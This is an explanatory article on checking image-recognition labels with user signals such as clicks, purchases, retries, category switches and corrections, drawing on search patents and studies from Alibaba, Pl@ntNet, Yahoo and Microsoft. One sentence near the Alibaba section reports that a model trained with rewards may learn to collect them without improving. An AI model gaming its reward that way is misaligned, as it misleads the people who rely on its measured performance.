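# Using clicks and other user behaviour to check automated image recognition

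## The idea and its origins

An image recognition system assigns a class or a description to a picture, and people then act on the result. They click on a product, photograph the object again, take a picture out of the wrong album or press a button to report a mistake. Search companies have logged such actions for more than twenty years, mostly to rank results better. These logs might also help find recognition errors without anyone having to look through the pictures.

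*Improving Object Recognition Using Post-Recognition Actions* (Zimmerman and Tran, 2020) proposes that recognition systems should learn from what people do after they receive a result. In its example, a shopper photographs a handbag to find out where to buy it. The search system returns a brown handbag and a fire-retardant sand bucket, and the shopper clicks the handbag. The click is some evidence that the system recognised the object, even though nobody asked the shopper. A click on the bucket, or a second photograph of the same bag, would have been evidence that it did not.

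Any recorded action of this kind is a user signal if someone uses it as evidence about the result. A user check is a procedure for deciding from user signals whether a label is probably wrong.

### Labels, confidence and error

A label is the class or description that a recognition system assigns to an image. The standard classifier is a neural network with a fixed list of classes. It turns the pixels into one raw score per class, z, and a function known as softmax converts the raw scores into positive shares that add up to one:

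p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest share becomes the label, and its share is the confidence score. For example, raw scores of 2.0 for "handbag", 1.5 for "sand bucket" and −0.5 for "shoe" give shares of about 59, 36 and 5 per cent, so the label is "handbag" with a confidence of 0.59. A search system may also keep the second-ranked class, which is one way a sand bucket can end up on the shopper's screen. The confidence score matches the real chance of being right only if somebody has calibrated the model, that is, adjusted it until labels with a confidence of 0.59 are correct about 59 per cent of the time.

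Alibaba's visual search worked along these lines in 2019. *Virtual ID Discovery from E-commerce Media at Alibaba* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that sorted each customer's photograph into one of 14 broad categories, such as shoes, dresses or bags, before the system searched that category for the product. If the network chose the wrong category, the search could not find the right product. Newer systems often use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, but the last step can be much the same. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model at Pinterest, which grades how well an image fits a search query on a scale from 1 to 5 by choosing the grade with the highest raw score.

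A misclassification is a label that is wrong for the image under the definition of the class in use. A shop that counts purses as handbags and a shop that does not will therefore disagree about whether the same label is an error. A false positive is an image that the system wrongly puts into a class, and a false negative is an image that it wrongly leaves out. If the system labels the shopper's photograph "sand bucket", that mistake is both a false positive for buckets and a false negative for handbags. Microsoft's *Google Photos*, a page of design guidance, documents a false positive from July 2020, in which the photo app filed a picture without any flowers under "Flowers" and the user could remove it with a "Remove results" button.

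*Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) separates three kinds of misclassified image: clean images, which a model gets wrong because it fitted its training pictures too closely or too loosely; corrupted images, such as photographs taken in fog; and adversarial images, which somebody makes deliberately to cause an error. In the best-known adversarial case, from 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made tiny changes across the pixels of a panda photograph, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon. According to *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people would probably not see the gibbon even if they had to choose, and slightly rotating or rescaling such a picture usually restores the original label.

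More recent models have the same weakness in other forms. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) studies a cruder attack on vision-language models, in which the attacker places a word in the picture. The word shifts the model's interpretation of the image towards the word's meaning, sometimes enough to change the label, though the new label is not always the word itself. Much of the appeal of a check that relies on people is that a shopper still sees a handbag when altered pixels lead the model to label it a sand bucket.

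### Feedback, given and inferred

Implicit feedback is evidence inferred from what people do for their own purposes, whereas explicit feedback is a judgement of the system that people give knowingly. Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, trace the distinction to research on information retrieval and add that people may give implicit feedback without knowing that anyone is using their actions as evidence. Of the 19 interactive learning systems they reviewed, seven relied on implicit feedback, eight on explicit and four on a mixture.

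Google Goggles, an app for searching with a phone camera, was an early example of image recognition that collected explicit feedback, rather than implicit feedback such as a shopper's click. McGee reported in *Google Goggles Gets Upgrade On Android Devices* that version 1.4 added a link labelled "Can you suggest a better result?" The user selected the relevant part of the photograph and typed a tag. Softpedia (2011) quoted Google's promise to use the tags in categories where Goggles already had some success, such as artwork and wine bottles.

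A tag of this sort can serve as a correction, which is a user action that replaces the system's label with another. Corrections can also be implicit, as when a shopper switches the results from "buckets" to "bags" in order to continue shopping and incidentally provides a new label.

### The 2020 disclosure

Zimmerman and Tran published their text on 28 August 2020 as a defensive publication, a document that puts an idea on record so that nobody else can patent it. It counts as a Google disclosure, although the text names no company. They start from the observation that users can reword a typed query but typically can't reword a photograph. Someone who types "jaguar" and gets results about cats can then type "jaguar cars", and the search engine can learn from the second query what was wrong with the first results.

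One could simply ask users to grade each result. Zimmerman and Tran would keep such mechanisms where they exist but call them "burdensome and infrequently used". They give no figures, but the concern is common. *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) sets out plans for searching an archive of Mars images. The plans include a way for users to report misclassified pictures, but the paper leaves open how much feedback users will be willing to give.

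In the proposed procedure, the system receives an image, applies its recognition model and returns results. If the user permits it, the system then records what the user does next and uses the record to adjust the model. A click on the handbag link counts as a success, and a purchase of the handbag counts as a stronger one. A shorter time to a successful query also counts as a success, on the theory that the user has learned new words for the object. A request to analyse a new, similar image counts as a failure, because a satisfied user would have no reason to try again. Zimmerman and Tran also list new voice and text queries among the actions to record, but do not settle what these mean.

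The record can feed both the recognition model that all users share and an "affinity model" of the individual user, which helps to guess an object's class when the recognition model has low confidence. If a shopper has searched for many bags, the system would then be more likely to identify an unclear object as a bag. This second use calls for some caution, because a shopper's interest in bags is weak evidence of what is in their next photograph.

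Zimmerman and Tran propose this scheme but report no experiment, so they have no count of how often clicks matched the true label. They also aim to improve a model rather than check one. Still, training a model on clicks as successes means accepting a click as evidence that the label was right. The scheme therefore includes a user check and can be no better than that check.

### From search-engine patents to the present

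Most elements of the idea were already old by 2020. Thrall (2009), in *Click-through re-ranking of images and other data*, a Yahoo patent filed in December 2003, scored images by dividing their actual clicks by the clicks expected from their position on the page. An Ask.com patent application from 2005, *Methods and apparatuses to determine adult images by query association*, used queries and clicks to detect pornographic images without analysing the pictures. Around 2010, researchers tried click logs as a substitute for hand-made labels. *Reliability and effectiveness of clickthrough data for automatic image annotation* reported a test on 97,628 photographs in which a mixture of click-based and manual training data worked better than manual data alone, despite the noise in the clicks. Smith, Brien and Ashman (2012), in *Evaluating implicit judgments from image search clickthrough data*,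 noted that selecting a result can be interpreted as confirming its relevance, but that others had questioned the reliability of such data.

In these early systems people typed words and clicked on pictures, whereas in Goggles the picture was the query. Petrou (2011), in *Architecture for responding to a visual query*, an application that dates from August 2010, calls the selection of a result implicit feedback that the result was relevant, and a user's correction of a misread word explicit feedback. This is the core of the 2020 disclosure, ten years earlier. Petrou, who also presented Goggles in the talk *Search by Sight*, makes a distinction that Zimmerman and Tran do not, between picking the correct answer from several of the same type, such as the right person from a list of similar faces, and picking the type of answer, such as the text on a magazine page rather than the advertisements.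 The first kind of choice bears on whether the system recognised the picture, while the second mostly shows what the user wanted.

By 2019 Alibaba was training its classifier on clicks and category switches, without any human annotation. Since then the idea has changed less than the search tools around it. Image search now offers some of the rewording that Zimmerman and Tran found missing. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode*, reported in November that a button on Google's image results leads to follow-up queries in the company's AI search features. A user who gets buckets may therefore be able to ask for bags, and that follow-up is a user signal much like the query "jaguar cars".

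Outsiders see little of this traffic. *Google Search Console gains Lens and Circle to Search data, without queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google began to give website owners data on searches by photograph and screenshot, but without the queries. A shop can learn from these data that such searches involve its pages, but not what the customer photographed, so it cannot use them to check an image's label.

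Pinterest now uses its vision-language model to grade search results alongside the usual counts of clicks and saves, because position, presentation and attention affect those counts regardless of content. Wang and colleagues report that the model gave exactly the same grade as human annotators in 82.9 per cent of cases. The model still relies partly on clicks, since its inputs include the queries that led many users to engage with an image.

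In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared text-search ranking models trained on clicks with models trained on labels from a language model. Clicks gave better rankings for frequent queries, and the language model's labels gave better rankings for the rest. This is a problem for the handbag case, because a photograph that one shopper has just taken is a very rare query.

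### The argument in five premises

A click is less direct evidence that a label is correct than it may seem. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) tracked the eye movements of people using web search and compared their clicks with manual judgements of the results. They found clicks "informative but biased". Clicks were reasonably accurate on average as preferences for one result over another, but difficult to interpret as absolute judgements. The shopper's click is therefore fairly direct evidence for "handbag rather than bucket", but concluding that the label is correct takes further assumptions, which Zimmerman and Tran do not spell out.

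There are five of them, and a serious failure of any one can spoil the inference. For example, too few reactions leave a check inconclusive, while forged reactions can produce a wrong result with high confidence.

1. People behave differently when the label is wrong. If one shopper in ten (an illustrative figure) took a second photograph whether the label was right or wrong, the second photograph would carry no information about the label.

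2. The system shows the result and the user looks at it. A shopper cannot react to a handbag that sits unseen at the bottom of the page, or to one that the system left out altogether.

3. The user can recognise the mistake. Anyone can tell a handbag from a sand bucket. But Petrou's reasons for building visual search included people who want to know the name of a flower or a bird in a picture, and they are badly placed to notice a wrong name.

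4. Enough reactions arrive in time. *Constructing an Interaction Behavior Model for Web Image Search* (2018) points to an obstacle peculiar to pictures: the image on the results page is often all the user needs, so people have less reason to click and click data are sparse. A check also has to reach its verdict before the wrong label has done its damage.

5. The reactions are honest and human. Yahoo's patent already provided for the removal of repeated clicks by one user on the same image, so that no individual could push a picture up the rankings. In the same document Thrall remarked that the users doing the clicking are usually human beings, but need not be.

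## What different user actions say about an error

People behave differently when a label is wrong, but some of their actions show it much more clearly than others. System builders don't even agree on whether a click counts for or against a result. *Visual Search at Alibaba* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2018) treated the products that shoppers clicked as correct matches for their photographs. *OneVision* (Zheng, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes visual search at Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. In the last stage of training there, products that shoppers bought are positive examples, while those they clicked but did not buy are negative examples, just like those they never clicked.

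Both choices suit their purpose, since Alibaba wanted to find the identical product and Kuaishou also wanted to put first what the shopper was likely to buy. Anyone who wants to check a label instead needs to know how much more often people take a given action when the label is wrong, and what else could make them take it.

### Clicks and missing clicks

A click on a result suggests that it resembles the item in the photograph. If a shopper photographs a handbag and clicks on a handbag in the results, the system probably recognised the item correctly. But people also click by accident, or because a different product looks nicer or costs less. A sand bucket in a list of handbags might get a few clicks just because it looks out of place.

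The Alibaba team kept a clicked product as a positive example only if its picture was close enough to the shopper's photograph on a numerical measure of visual similarity. This filter is sensible for training but risky when clicks are used to check the recognition system, because if the similarity measure confuses bags with buckets, the filter will remove the clicks that would have revealed the confusion.

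A missing click is weaker evidence. The shopper may not have looked at the result, or may have clicked another one just like it. As the Alibaba team pointed out, a search can return many pictures of the identical product, of which the shopper opens only one or two. If a page shows ten pictures of the right handbag and the shopper clicks one (an illustrative case), a naive count would record nine errors where there are none. The team therefore used an unclicked picture d as a negative example for a photograph q only if d was far enough from both q and the clicked picture c:

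min[dist(d, q), dist(d, c)] ≥ γ

Here dist is the visual distance and γ is a threshold. The nine handbags fail this test and drop out, while a bucket would normally pass and remain as a negative example. A search that ends without any click is somewhat stronger evidence of an error than a single unclicked result, though people also give up because the prices are too high or because they are interrupted.

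### Purchases and second attempts

A purchase is better evidence than a click that shoppers found something they wanted, because few people buy something by accident. *MIM* (2025), a paper on modelling shoppers' interests at Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, drew about 140 million training pairs from six months of purchase logs in visual search.

A shopper may buy something other than what they photographed. In *Pailitao-MMSearch*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a new model for Alibaba's visual search. They mention a user who clicks on a cup and then buys a matching cup sleeve, and they use such sequences to teach the model which products go together. If the search had begun with a photograph of the cup, using the purchase to identify the object would mislabel the cup as a sleeve.

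The lack of a purchase is almost no evidence about the label. A shopper who opens the page of the right handbag but finds it too expensive produces a negative example in Kuaishou's scheme. Counting this as a negative may be good for sales, but it would be a false alarm in a check of the label. Kuaishou combines behaviour with other checks to decide which pictures show the same product. Zheng and colleagues took pairs of pictures from search logs, filtered them by visual similarity, had a vision-language model verify them and then inspected them by hand.

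Zimmerman and Tran count a new photograph of a similar object as a failure. This is a reasonable guess, since taking another photograph requires some effort, but the first photograph may have been blurred, or the user may want to show the object from another side. The plant identification service Pl@ntNet, described in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), accepts several pictures of the same plant in one query, so an extra photograph there is normal use.

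It also helps to know what changed between the attempts. Ye and colleagues found in their search logs that models returned similar dresses even when the user had asked for a "jumpsuit". That user has good reason to try again, but the system may have recognised the photograph correctly and ignored the word.

### Corrections and reports

A correction is usually stronger evidence than a retry, because the user rejects one label and supplies another. Even so, people change or remove labels for reasons that have nothing to do with recognition. Google Photos groups pictures by the faces in them, and users can take a picture out of a person's album. Android Police's *You can now tell Google Photos why a pic doesn't belong* (2019) reported that the web version had begun to ask for a reason, with five options:

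- not a person
- wrong person
- not the main subject
- blurry or poor quality
- offensive

Of the five reasons a user can choose from the menu when removing a picture, only "not a person" and "wrong person" mean that the label was wrong. A user may also remove a correctly labelled picture because it is blurry. Without the menu, all five kinds of removal would look the same in the log, so the extra tap makes removals a good deal more useful for finding errors.

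The app also asks for corrections before anybody complains. According to Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, it may suggest merging two groups of pictures, and the user can answer "Same", "Different" or "Not sure". The last option is valuable because without it some people would guess, and their guesses would be recorded as judgements. Google also explains that a picture without a visible face can enter a group if it was taken at about the same time as others and the person is wearing the same clothes. Removing such a picture corrects the grouping but is not evidence that the face matching failed.

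A report is explicit feedback that something is wrong, but the problem may not be a recognition error. People may report a picture because it offends them, they dislike the seller or the whole page is useless. A report also does not supply the right label unless the operator asks for one on the form, as Google did in Goggles.

### Category switches at Alibaba

Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe how an image search system can learn from shoppers' corrections. The system assigns each photograph to one of 14 categories. If the shopper clicks a product in that category, the click is logged as a "first-click", an easy training example that pairs the photograph with the predicted category. If the shopper clicks nothing there, switches to another category and clicks a product, the click is logged as a "switch-click". The predicted category then becomes a negative label for the photograph, and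 the category of the clicked product becomes a positive one.

Switching categories is better evidence of an error when the shopper then clicks on an item in the new category. Merely looking around there does not produce a positive label. Even with a click, the original label may have been correct. A photograph of a woman in a dress with a handbag on her arm may be labelled "dress", and a shopper who wants the bag will switch to "bags".

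To learn from a switch, the network needs a penalty for scoring the abandoned category too high. Training adjusts the network to make this penalty, known as the loss, as small as possible. If a is the raw score of the abandoned category and c the raw score of the clicked one, a suitable loss is:

max(0, 1 + a − c)²

The loss is zero once the clicked category scores at least one point higher than the category the shopper switched from. Suppose the network gives a handbag a score of 2.0 for "accessories" and 0.5 for "bags", and the shopper switches from accessories to bags. The loss is (1 + 2.0 − 0.5)² = 6.25. If training reverses the two scores, 1 + 0.5 − 2.0 is negative, so the loss is zero.

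The paper prints the formula as max(0, (1 − a + c)²), with the signs of a and c reversed. In the same example, this gives a loss of 0.25 before training and 6.25 afterwards, so training with it would push the network towards the category that shoppers had abandoned. The square is also misplaced, because a square is never negative and so the comparison with zero has no effect. Both are probably printing errors, since the paper describes the purpose of the loss correctly and the finished system made fewer mistakes.

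Besides switches, the team used co-clicks, which occur when a shopper clicks two products after the same search. A separate branch of the network learned from these. The team linked the detailed product categories that shoppers clicked together and grouped them into 100 clusters, or "virtual IDs", which served as labels in place of human annotation. The final system combined the two branches. The team tested it on 200,000 user photographs with known correct categories and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the highest-scoring category was right.

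| Classifier | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model previously in use | 72.88% |
| Branch trained on first-clicks and switch-clicks | 75.65% |
| Branch trained on virtual IDs | 76.48% |
| Both branches combined | 82.3% |

An increase of more than nine points is large, but it is unclear how much came from switches. The team also ran an ablation, which adds or removes components to see what each contributes. Accuracy rose at each step as the team added easy examples, then the categories shoppers had switched to, then the ones they had abandoned. The team concludes that switches are valuable but does not state their share of the increase in the text.

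According to the team's 2018 paper, the old model also used an older type of network and learned from pictures in the shop's inventory, while the new one learned from shoppers' own photographs. Some of the improvement may come from the better network and more suitable pictures.

The paper gives the precision for each category, which is the share of the photographs placed there that belonged there. The combined system had higher overall accuracy than the virtual-ID branch alone, but lower precision in 11 of the 14 categories. For "digital" products, precision fell from about 83 to 73 per cent. Both results are possible because a classifier can reach high precision in most categories by putting doubtful pictures under "others". A better average therefore does not guarantee better results for the category that somebody wants to check.

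Alibaba also compared the new system with the old one on live traffic. The click-through rate rose by 5.86 per cent on average. Zhang and colleagues give the average rise in the value of goods sold as 8.43 per cent in the text and 7.23 per cent in the table. The table is more likely to be right, because the plain mean of its 14 category gains is about 7.0 per cent. Somebody may have copied 8.43 from the wrong cell, since the table gives that figure as the rise in click-through rate for furniture. These gains don't measure how many labels were correct, and the live test also included a new way of matching products within a category.

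Alibaba has since become more cautious about relying on clicks alone. For the reinforcement learning stage of the 2026 model, in which a model earns a reward for good answers, Ye and colleagues compare each answer with several acceptable products, chosen using both expert annotation and transaction logs, "rather than a single logged click". They do this because shoppers can click only what the system has shown them, and because a model may learn to collect rewards without getting better at search. The 2026 model still learns from behaviour at other stages, and its training examples start from real sequences of clicks and purchases.

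### Clicks with the filter on and off

The user actions discussed so far concern a result on the page. *Identifying offensive content using user click data* (Parikh and Suresh, 2012), a Yahoo patent filed in 2007, instead uses the search mode in which people click. The label being checked is "offensive", and the search engine has a filter that removes images with that label. Parikh and Suresh were dissatisfied with automatic detectors that looked for large areas of bare skin, because these wrongly flagged images such as a family photograph at the beach.

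They assume that people are more likely to click offensive images when they have switched the filter off, especially if it is on by default and switching it off takes a deliberate step. For each image, the system calculates:

ratio = clicks with the filter on / clicks with the filter off

If an image's ratio of filtered to unfiltered clicks is below a threshold, the system labels it offensive and removes it from filtered searches. If the ratio is above a second threshold, the system labels the image inoffensive. With illustrative thresholds of 0.5 and 2, an image with 40 filtered and 200 unfiltered clicks has a ratio of 0.2 and is labelled offensive. A beach photograph with 900 filtered and 300 unfiltered clicks has a ratio of 3 and stays in the results.

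The ratio also depends on how many people use each mode. Suppose that 5 per cent of viewers click the beach photograph in each mode. If 10,000 people see it with the filter on and 1,000 with the filter off, it gets 500 and 50 clicks, a ratio of 10. If the viewer numbers are reversed, it gets 50 and 500 clicks, so the ratio is 0.1 and the system flags it. The patent's main claim uses click counts. Comparing click-through rates instead would solve this problem, because the ratio would be 1 in both cases.

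Parikh and Suresh did see another weakness, which is that an image with three clicks can have the same ratio as one with 3,000. They suggest a score that gives more weight to larger numbers:

score = log(log(A) × log(2R))

A is the total number of clicks and R is the share of them made with the filter off. If all clicks come from unfiltered searches, three clicks give a score of −0.27 and 3,000 give 1.71, using natural logarithms. But when R is one half or less, log(2R) is zero or negative and the outer logarithm is undefined. The formula therefore gives no score to any image that gets at least half of its clicks in filtered searches, as most harmless pictures presumably do.

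The patent's worked example does not help. It gives the sum of 2,000 filtered and 1,000 unfiltered clicks as 5,000, but then divides the filtered clicks by 3,000. The result is below 0.85, so the image counts as inoffensive. By that rule, an image that people clicked only with the filter on would count as offensive.

A wrong flag is also hard to undo. Once the system has flagged an image, it no longer appears in filtered searches, so users there can't give it the clicks that would clear it. The image in the first example stays at 40 filtered clicks, so after another 200 unfiltered clicks its ratio drops from 0.2 to 0.1. If the system counts only recent clicks, which the patent also allows, the ratio eventually falls to zero. The patent provides for review by a human editor, and without a step like this, the second threshold can't help an image that is already flagged. The search engine could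 also show flagged images to a few users with the filter on, but those users have not asked to see them.

Ask.com's earlier application, *Methods and apparatuses to determine adult images by query association*, describes a system that classifies images by what people were looking for when they chose them. *Ask.com Using Queries to Detect and Filter Adult Content*, an article about the application, explains the procedure. The system uses a list of words to identify adult queries and presumes that all others are clean. If enough people pick an image after an adult query, the system can tag it as adult. It can also tag an image that people often pick in the same session as known adult images. The system then leaves tagged images out of the results for clean queries.

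This method depends on the word list and on people's reasons for picking an image, but not on how many people switch a filter off. If users search for an actress's name together with an adult term and then click an ordinary portrait of her, the portrait may get the tag and disappear from clean searches for her name. Nobody can then click it after a clean search, so a wrong tag is as hard to undo as a wrong flag at Yahoo.

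In *Behavioral Classification on the Click Graph*, Microsoft researchers Szummer and Craswell (2008) used two weeks of image-search clicks to link each query to the web pages whose images people had clicked. The resulting network had 346,000 queries and 2.5 million pages. They started with 1,000 items already labelled "adult" or "not adult" and estimated the labels of others using random walks, which move between queries and pages along the clicks. An item gets the label of the known items from which a walk would most probably have reached it.

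The test set consisted of 5,000 cases that a text-based classifier had been uncertain about, half of them adult content. The best version labelled 80.2 per cent of them correctly, compared with 73.9 per cent for copying the label of the nearest known item and 50 per cent for guessing. Clicks therefore provided information about content that the text classifier could not judge. An error rate of one in five is too high for removing pages automatically, but it might be low enough for choosing which pages a person should look at first.

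### Weighing the people who correct

The Microsoft network gives every user's click the same weight, while Pl@ntNet, which still learns from its users' corrections, gives more weight to people who have shown that they know plants. Pl@ntNet answers each query with a ranked list of species. The user can share the observation under the species the model proposed or choose another, and other users can confirm the name or suggest a different one. Keeping the proposed name takes no effort or knowledge, so it is weaker evidence than replacing it.

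Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, explain how the system combines these votes. Each user has a weight that grows with n, the number of species that the user has identified correctly so far:

weight = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

Species in the user's own observations count fully towards n. Species the user named only by voting on other people's pictures count one tenth, because someone standing next to a plant can see more than someone looking at a photograph. The system accepts a name if the votes for it have a total weight of at least 2 and make up at least 70 per cent of the total vote weight on that observation.

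A newcomer has a weight of 0.74 and cannot get a name accepted alone, whereas a user credited with eight species has a weight of just over 2 and can. Suppose three newcomers confirm a wrong name. Their combined weight is 2.2, so the system accepts it. If a botanist with 100 species then votes for the right name, their weight of 8.2 gives that name 79 per cent of the total, and it replaces the wrong one, although it would have lost a simple majority vote by three to one.

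The weights matter because many users leave little evidence of their skill. Of the 823,251 users in a dataset of plants from south-western Europe, 310,564 had voted only once. Lefort and colleagues compared the voting results with the judgements of 98 botanists on 26,811 observations, and found that weighting users by the range of species they knew improved the labels. The method is somewhat circular, since "identified correctly" means that the user agrees with the name the system currently accepts. Users who share a mistake can therefore raise one another's weight.

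By 2026 Pl@ntNet had processed 1.4 billion queries and held 30 million publicly shared observations, about one for every 47 queries. Bourel and colleagues report that in March 2026 the model's first choice was right for 88.6 per cent of test images. These images come from the same curated collection the service uses for training, so the test would miss any error the model shares with the users who approved the labels.

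Two outside collections are more informative. The model was right for 86.4 per cent of the pictures in a Swiss dataset and 72.1 per cent in one from iNaturalist, another platform for amateur naturalists. Bourel and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the small size of the iNaturalist pictures. The Swiss result is close to Pl@ntNet's internal figure, which suggests that shared errors do not inflate that figure by much, at least for the 561 species in the Swiss dataset.

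## Relevance to the user and correctness of the label

Pl@ntNet asks its users for the name of a plant, so their votes at least concern the label. Most people who click on a picture have something else in mind. They want a bag, a wallpaper or a photograph for a newspaper, and they click on whatever serves that purpose. Anyone who uses their clicks to check a label has to keep four questions apart:

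- Is the label true of the image?
- Is the image relevant, that is, does it serve what the user wanted?
- Does the user like it?
- If the label is wrong, does the error matter?

A user check should test whether the label is correct, but a click depends mostly on whether the image is relevant and whether the user likes it.

### True, relevant and attractive

Suppose a system wrongly labels a photograph of a sports car "jaguar", a class defined as the animal. Someone who types "jaguar" to find cars will still click the photograph, and a check that counts clicks as confirmations will record the label as correct. The same person will scroll past a correctly labelled picture of the cat, so that label will look doubtful. More clicks from people looking for cars will not correct either mistake. In *Random Walks on the Click Graph*, a study of image-search logs at Microsoft, Craswell and Szummer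 (2007) note that people who type the same query may disagree about which results are relevant.

Whether people like an image is a separate complication. *Leveraging User Interaction Signals for Web Image Search*, a 2016 Yahoo paper by O'Hare, de Juan and colleagues, cites earlier research in which the qualities people most wanted in image results all concerned appearance, such as "colorful", "sharp" and "beautiful". People rated these above relevance, perhaps because the results they saw were already relevant.

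O'Hare and colleagues had professional editors grade 221,920 pairs of queries and images for relevance and, separately, for picture quality, then merged the two grades. On the merged scale, a correct but plain photograph can score no higher than "good", and a correct one that is badly out of focus is "bad", the same grade as a picture of the wrong subject. This makes sense for ranking, since few people want either picture. But a check of image recognition that used the merged grades would count correct labels as errors when the photograph was poor.

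Clicks contain information about the subject of a picture as well as its looks. O'Hare and colleagues added the click-through rate to a ranking model that had used no data on user behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the score for the top result rose from 0.66 to 0.74 for relevance and quality combined, and from 0.82 to 0.89 for relevance alone.

They also propose counting a picture's clicks over all queries as a sign of its attractiveness. A check of image labels could use this count to correct for attractiveness. For example, if people click a striking photograph of a lynx wrongly labelled "leopard" 8 per cent of the time whatever they typed, its 8 per cent after the query "leopard" is little evidence that the label is correct (all figures here are illustrative). A dull photograph of a real leopard might get 3 per cent after "leopard" and 0.5 per cent after other queries.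 The lynx has the higher click-through rate after "leopard", but only the leopard photograph is clicked more often after that query than after others.

This correction is limited because a search engine shows a picture only for queries it already connects with that picture. The "other queries" for the lynx will therefore include many about spotted cats. It is also unclear how well pooled clicks measure attractiveness. When O'Hare and colleagues added the pooled versions to their other behavioural measures, the score for the first ten results rose only from 0.779 to 0.781.

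### Why people search for images

Xie, He and colleagues (2017), in *Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines*, sorted image searches by purpose. Of 475 search sessions from the Chinese search engine Sogou, 56 per cent were to learn or compare something, 39 per cent were to find an image for further use, and 5 per cent were just to pass the time.

The team then gave 35 students 12 search tasks and recorded what they did. Students who searched for amusement clicked most, and those who wanted to learn something clicked least. One of the learning tasks was to find the name of a flower, so clicks were fewest in the kind of search where a correct label matters a great deal.

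New queries were most common when students needed an image for a slide or a poster. Xie and colleagues explain that people try different styles until the result looks acceptable. A check that treats every new query as a sign of a recognition error would therefore count a lot of ordinary design work as errors.

Knowing the purpose of each search would help, but it is hard to infer. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it from timing and mouse movements before the first scroll. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for always guessing the most common purpose. That is not good enough for deciding which individual clicks to trust.

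### How often clicked results are relevant

*Reliability and effectiveness of clickthrough data for automatic image annotation*, by Tsikrika, Diou and colleagues, collects several older measurements. In text search, the share of clicked documents that were relevant was low. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) found that 39 per cent were relevant and another 29 per cent partly relevant. *Using Clicks as Implicit Judgments* (Scholer, Shokouhi and colleagues, 2008) found that 52 per cent were relevant.

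Scholer and colleagues also compared search systems of different quality. Clicking varied a lot between people and between topics, but not systematically with the quality of the results. A change in who is searching could therefore set off any check that treats a fall in clicks as an alarm.

Clicks on images are much more reliable. In a 2009 experiment by Smith and Ashman, which Tsikrika and colleagues also cite, 88 per cent of clicked images were relevant to the query. Craswell and Szummer found 75 per cent for 45 randomly chosen queries. They judged strictly. For the query "vassily kandinsky", they would have rejected a painting by Miró, although someone who can't tell the two painters apart might click it.

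The thumbnail probably explains most of the difference. A text result shows a title and a few lines, so the user often has to open the page to judge it. An image result is a small copy of the picture, and people can compare several before they click. Smith and colleagues, who confirmed in 2012 that image clicks can be more reliable than text clicks, add that image results have a less obvious order. Thumbnails fail when the important detail is small. Craswell and Szummer give the example of group photographs, where it can be hard to see who is present.

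These percentages still don't show how much information a click adds. If 88 per cent of all the images on a page are relevant, random clicks would be expected to reach the same figure. Suppose users click 10 per cent of the relevant images and 2 per cent of the irrelevant ones (again illustrative figures). If 80 per cent of the images are relevant, about 95 per cent of the clicked ones will be. If only 20 per cent are relevant, the figure drops to about 56 per cent, even though users click relevant and irrelevant images at the same rates as before.

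Smith and colleagues found evidence that the precision of the search system influences the accuracy of clicks, at least when people are looking for information. A check based on clicks may therefore be least reliable for the classes that the system recognises worst.

These studies also differ from the case of the shopper with the handbag. In the studies, a click after a typed query links a word to the clicked picture, but the label "handbag" applies to the shopper's own photograph. The shopper's click supports that label only if the clicked product and the photographed one belong to the same class.

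### Clicks as labels for news photographs

Tsikrika and colleagues tested whether the words people type correctly label the picture they click, not only whether the picture is relevant to them. They used the 97,628 photographs mentioned earlier, from the Belgian news agency Belga, and 101 days of the agency's search logs from 2007. Belga's customers, mainly journalists, had clicked 35,894 of the photographs after 9,605 different queries.

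The team chose 25 concepts, such as "tennis", "fire" and "war", and collected the images that people had clicked after entering matching queries. They measured the precision of these click labels by checking which images showed the concept.

Mean precision was 0.84 when the query had to match the concept's name exactly, but only nine of the 25 concepts had any matching images. Accepting longer queries that contained the name, such as "tall building" for "building", reduced the mean to 0.77. Adding related keywords reduced it to about 0.44.

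The team also tried the click graph, which links each query to the images people clicked after it. They took the images clicked for a concept, found the other queries that had led to clicks on those images, and added every image clicked after any of those queries. For instance, if people clicked one image after both "fire" and "flames", other images clicked after "flames" also got the label "fire". The mean precision was only 0.28. This mean covers more concepts than the 0.84 does, but for the nine concepts with exact matches it is still only about 0.33.

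| Concept | Images from exact queries | Precision | Images from the click graph | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula One | 9 | 0.89 | 84 | 0.90 |
| Basketball | 7 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Fire | 5 | 1.00 | 169 | 0.44 |
| Soccer | 329 | 0.78 | 6,233 | 0.42 |
| Tennis | 6 | 1.00 | 533 | 0.31 |
| Volleyball | 23 | 0.96 | 710 | 0.07 |
| Anderlecht (football club) | 212 | 0.65 | 4,927 | 0.06 |
| Red Devils (Belgian football team) | 23 | 0.87 | 3,039 | 0.04 |
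| Club Brugge (football club) | 31 | 0.68 | 3,610 | 0.03 |

The expansion worsened results most for the football teams. People can find a photograph of a match between Club Brugge and Anderlecht under either club's name or under "soccer", so the network probably connects each club to football in general. The perfect scores for fire and tennis are less impressive because they are based on only five and six images, respectively.

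"War" had no exact matches. Looser matching found seven images, two of which showed war. A journalist writing about a war may need a picture of a minister or a border crossing, and such a picture can be highly relevant without showing any fighting. People can also disagree about what a photograph has to show to count as a picture of war. Clicks can't settle this, so somebody has to define the class before the labels are checked.

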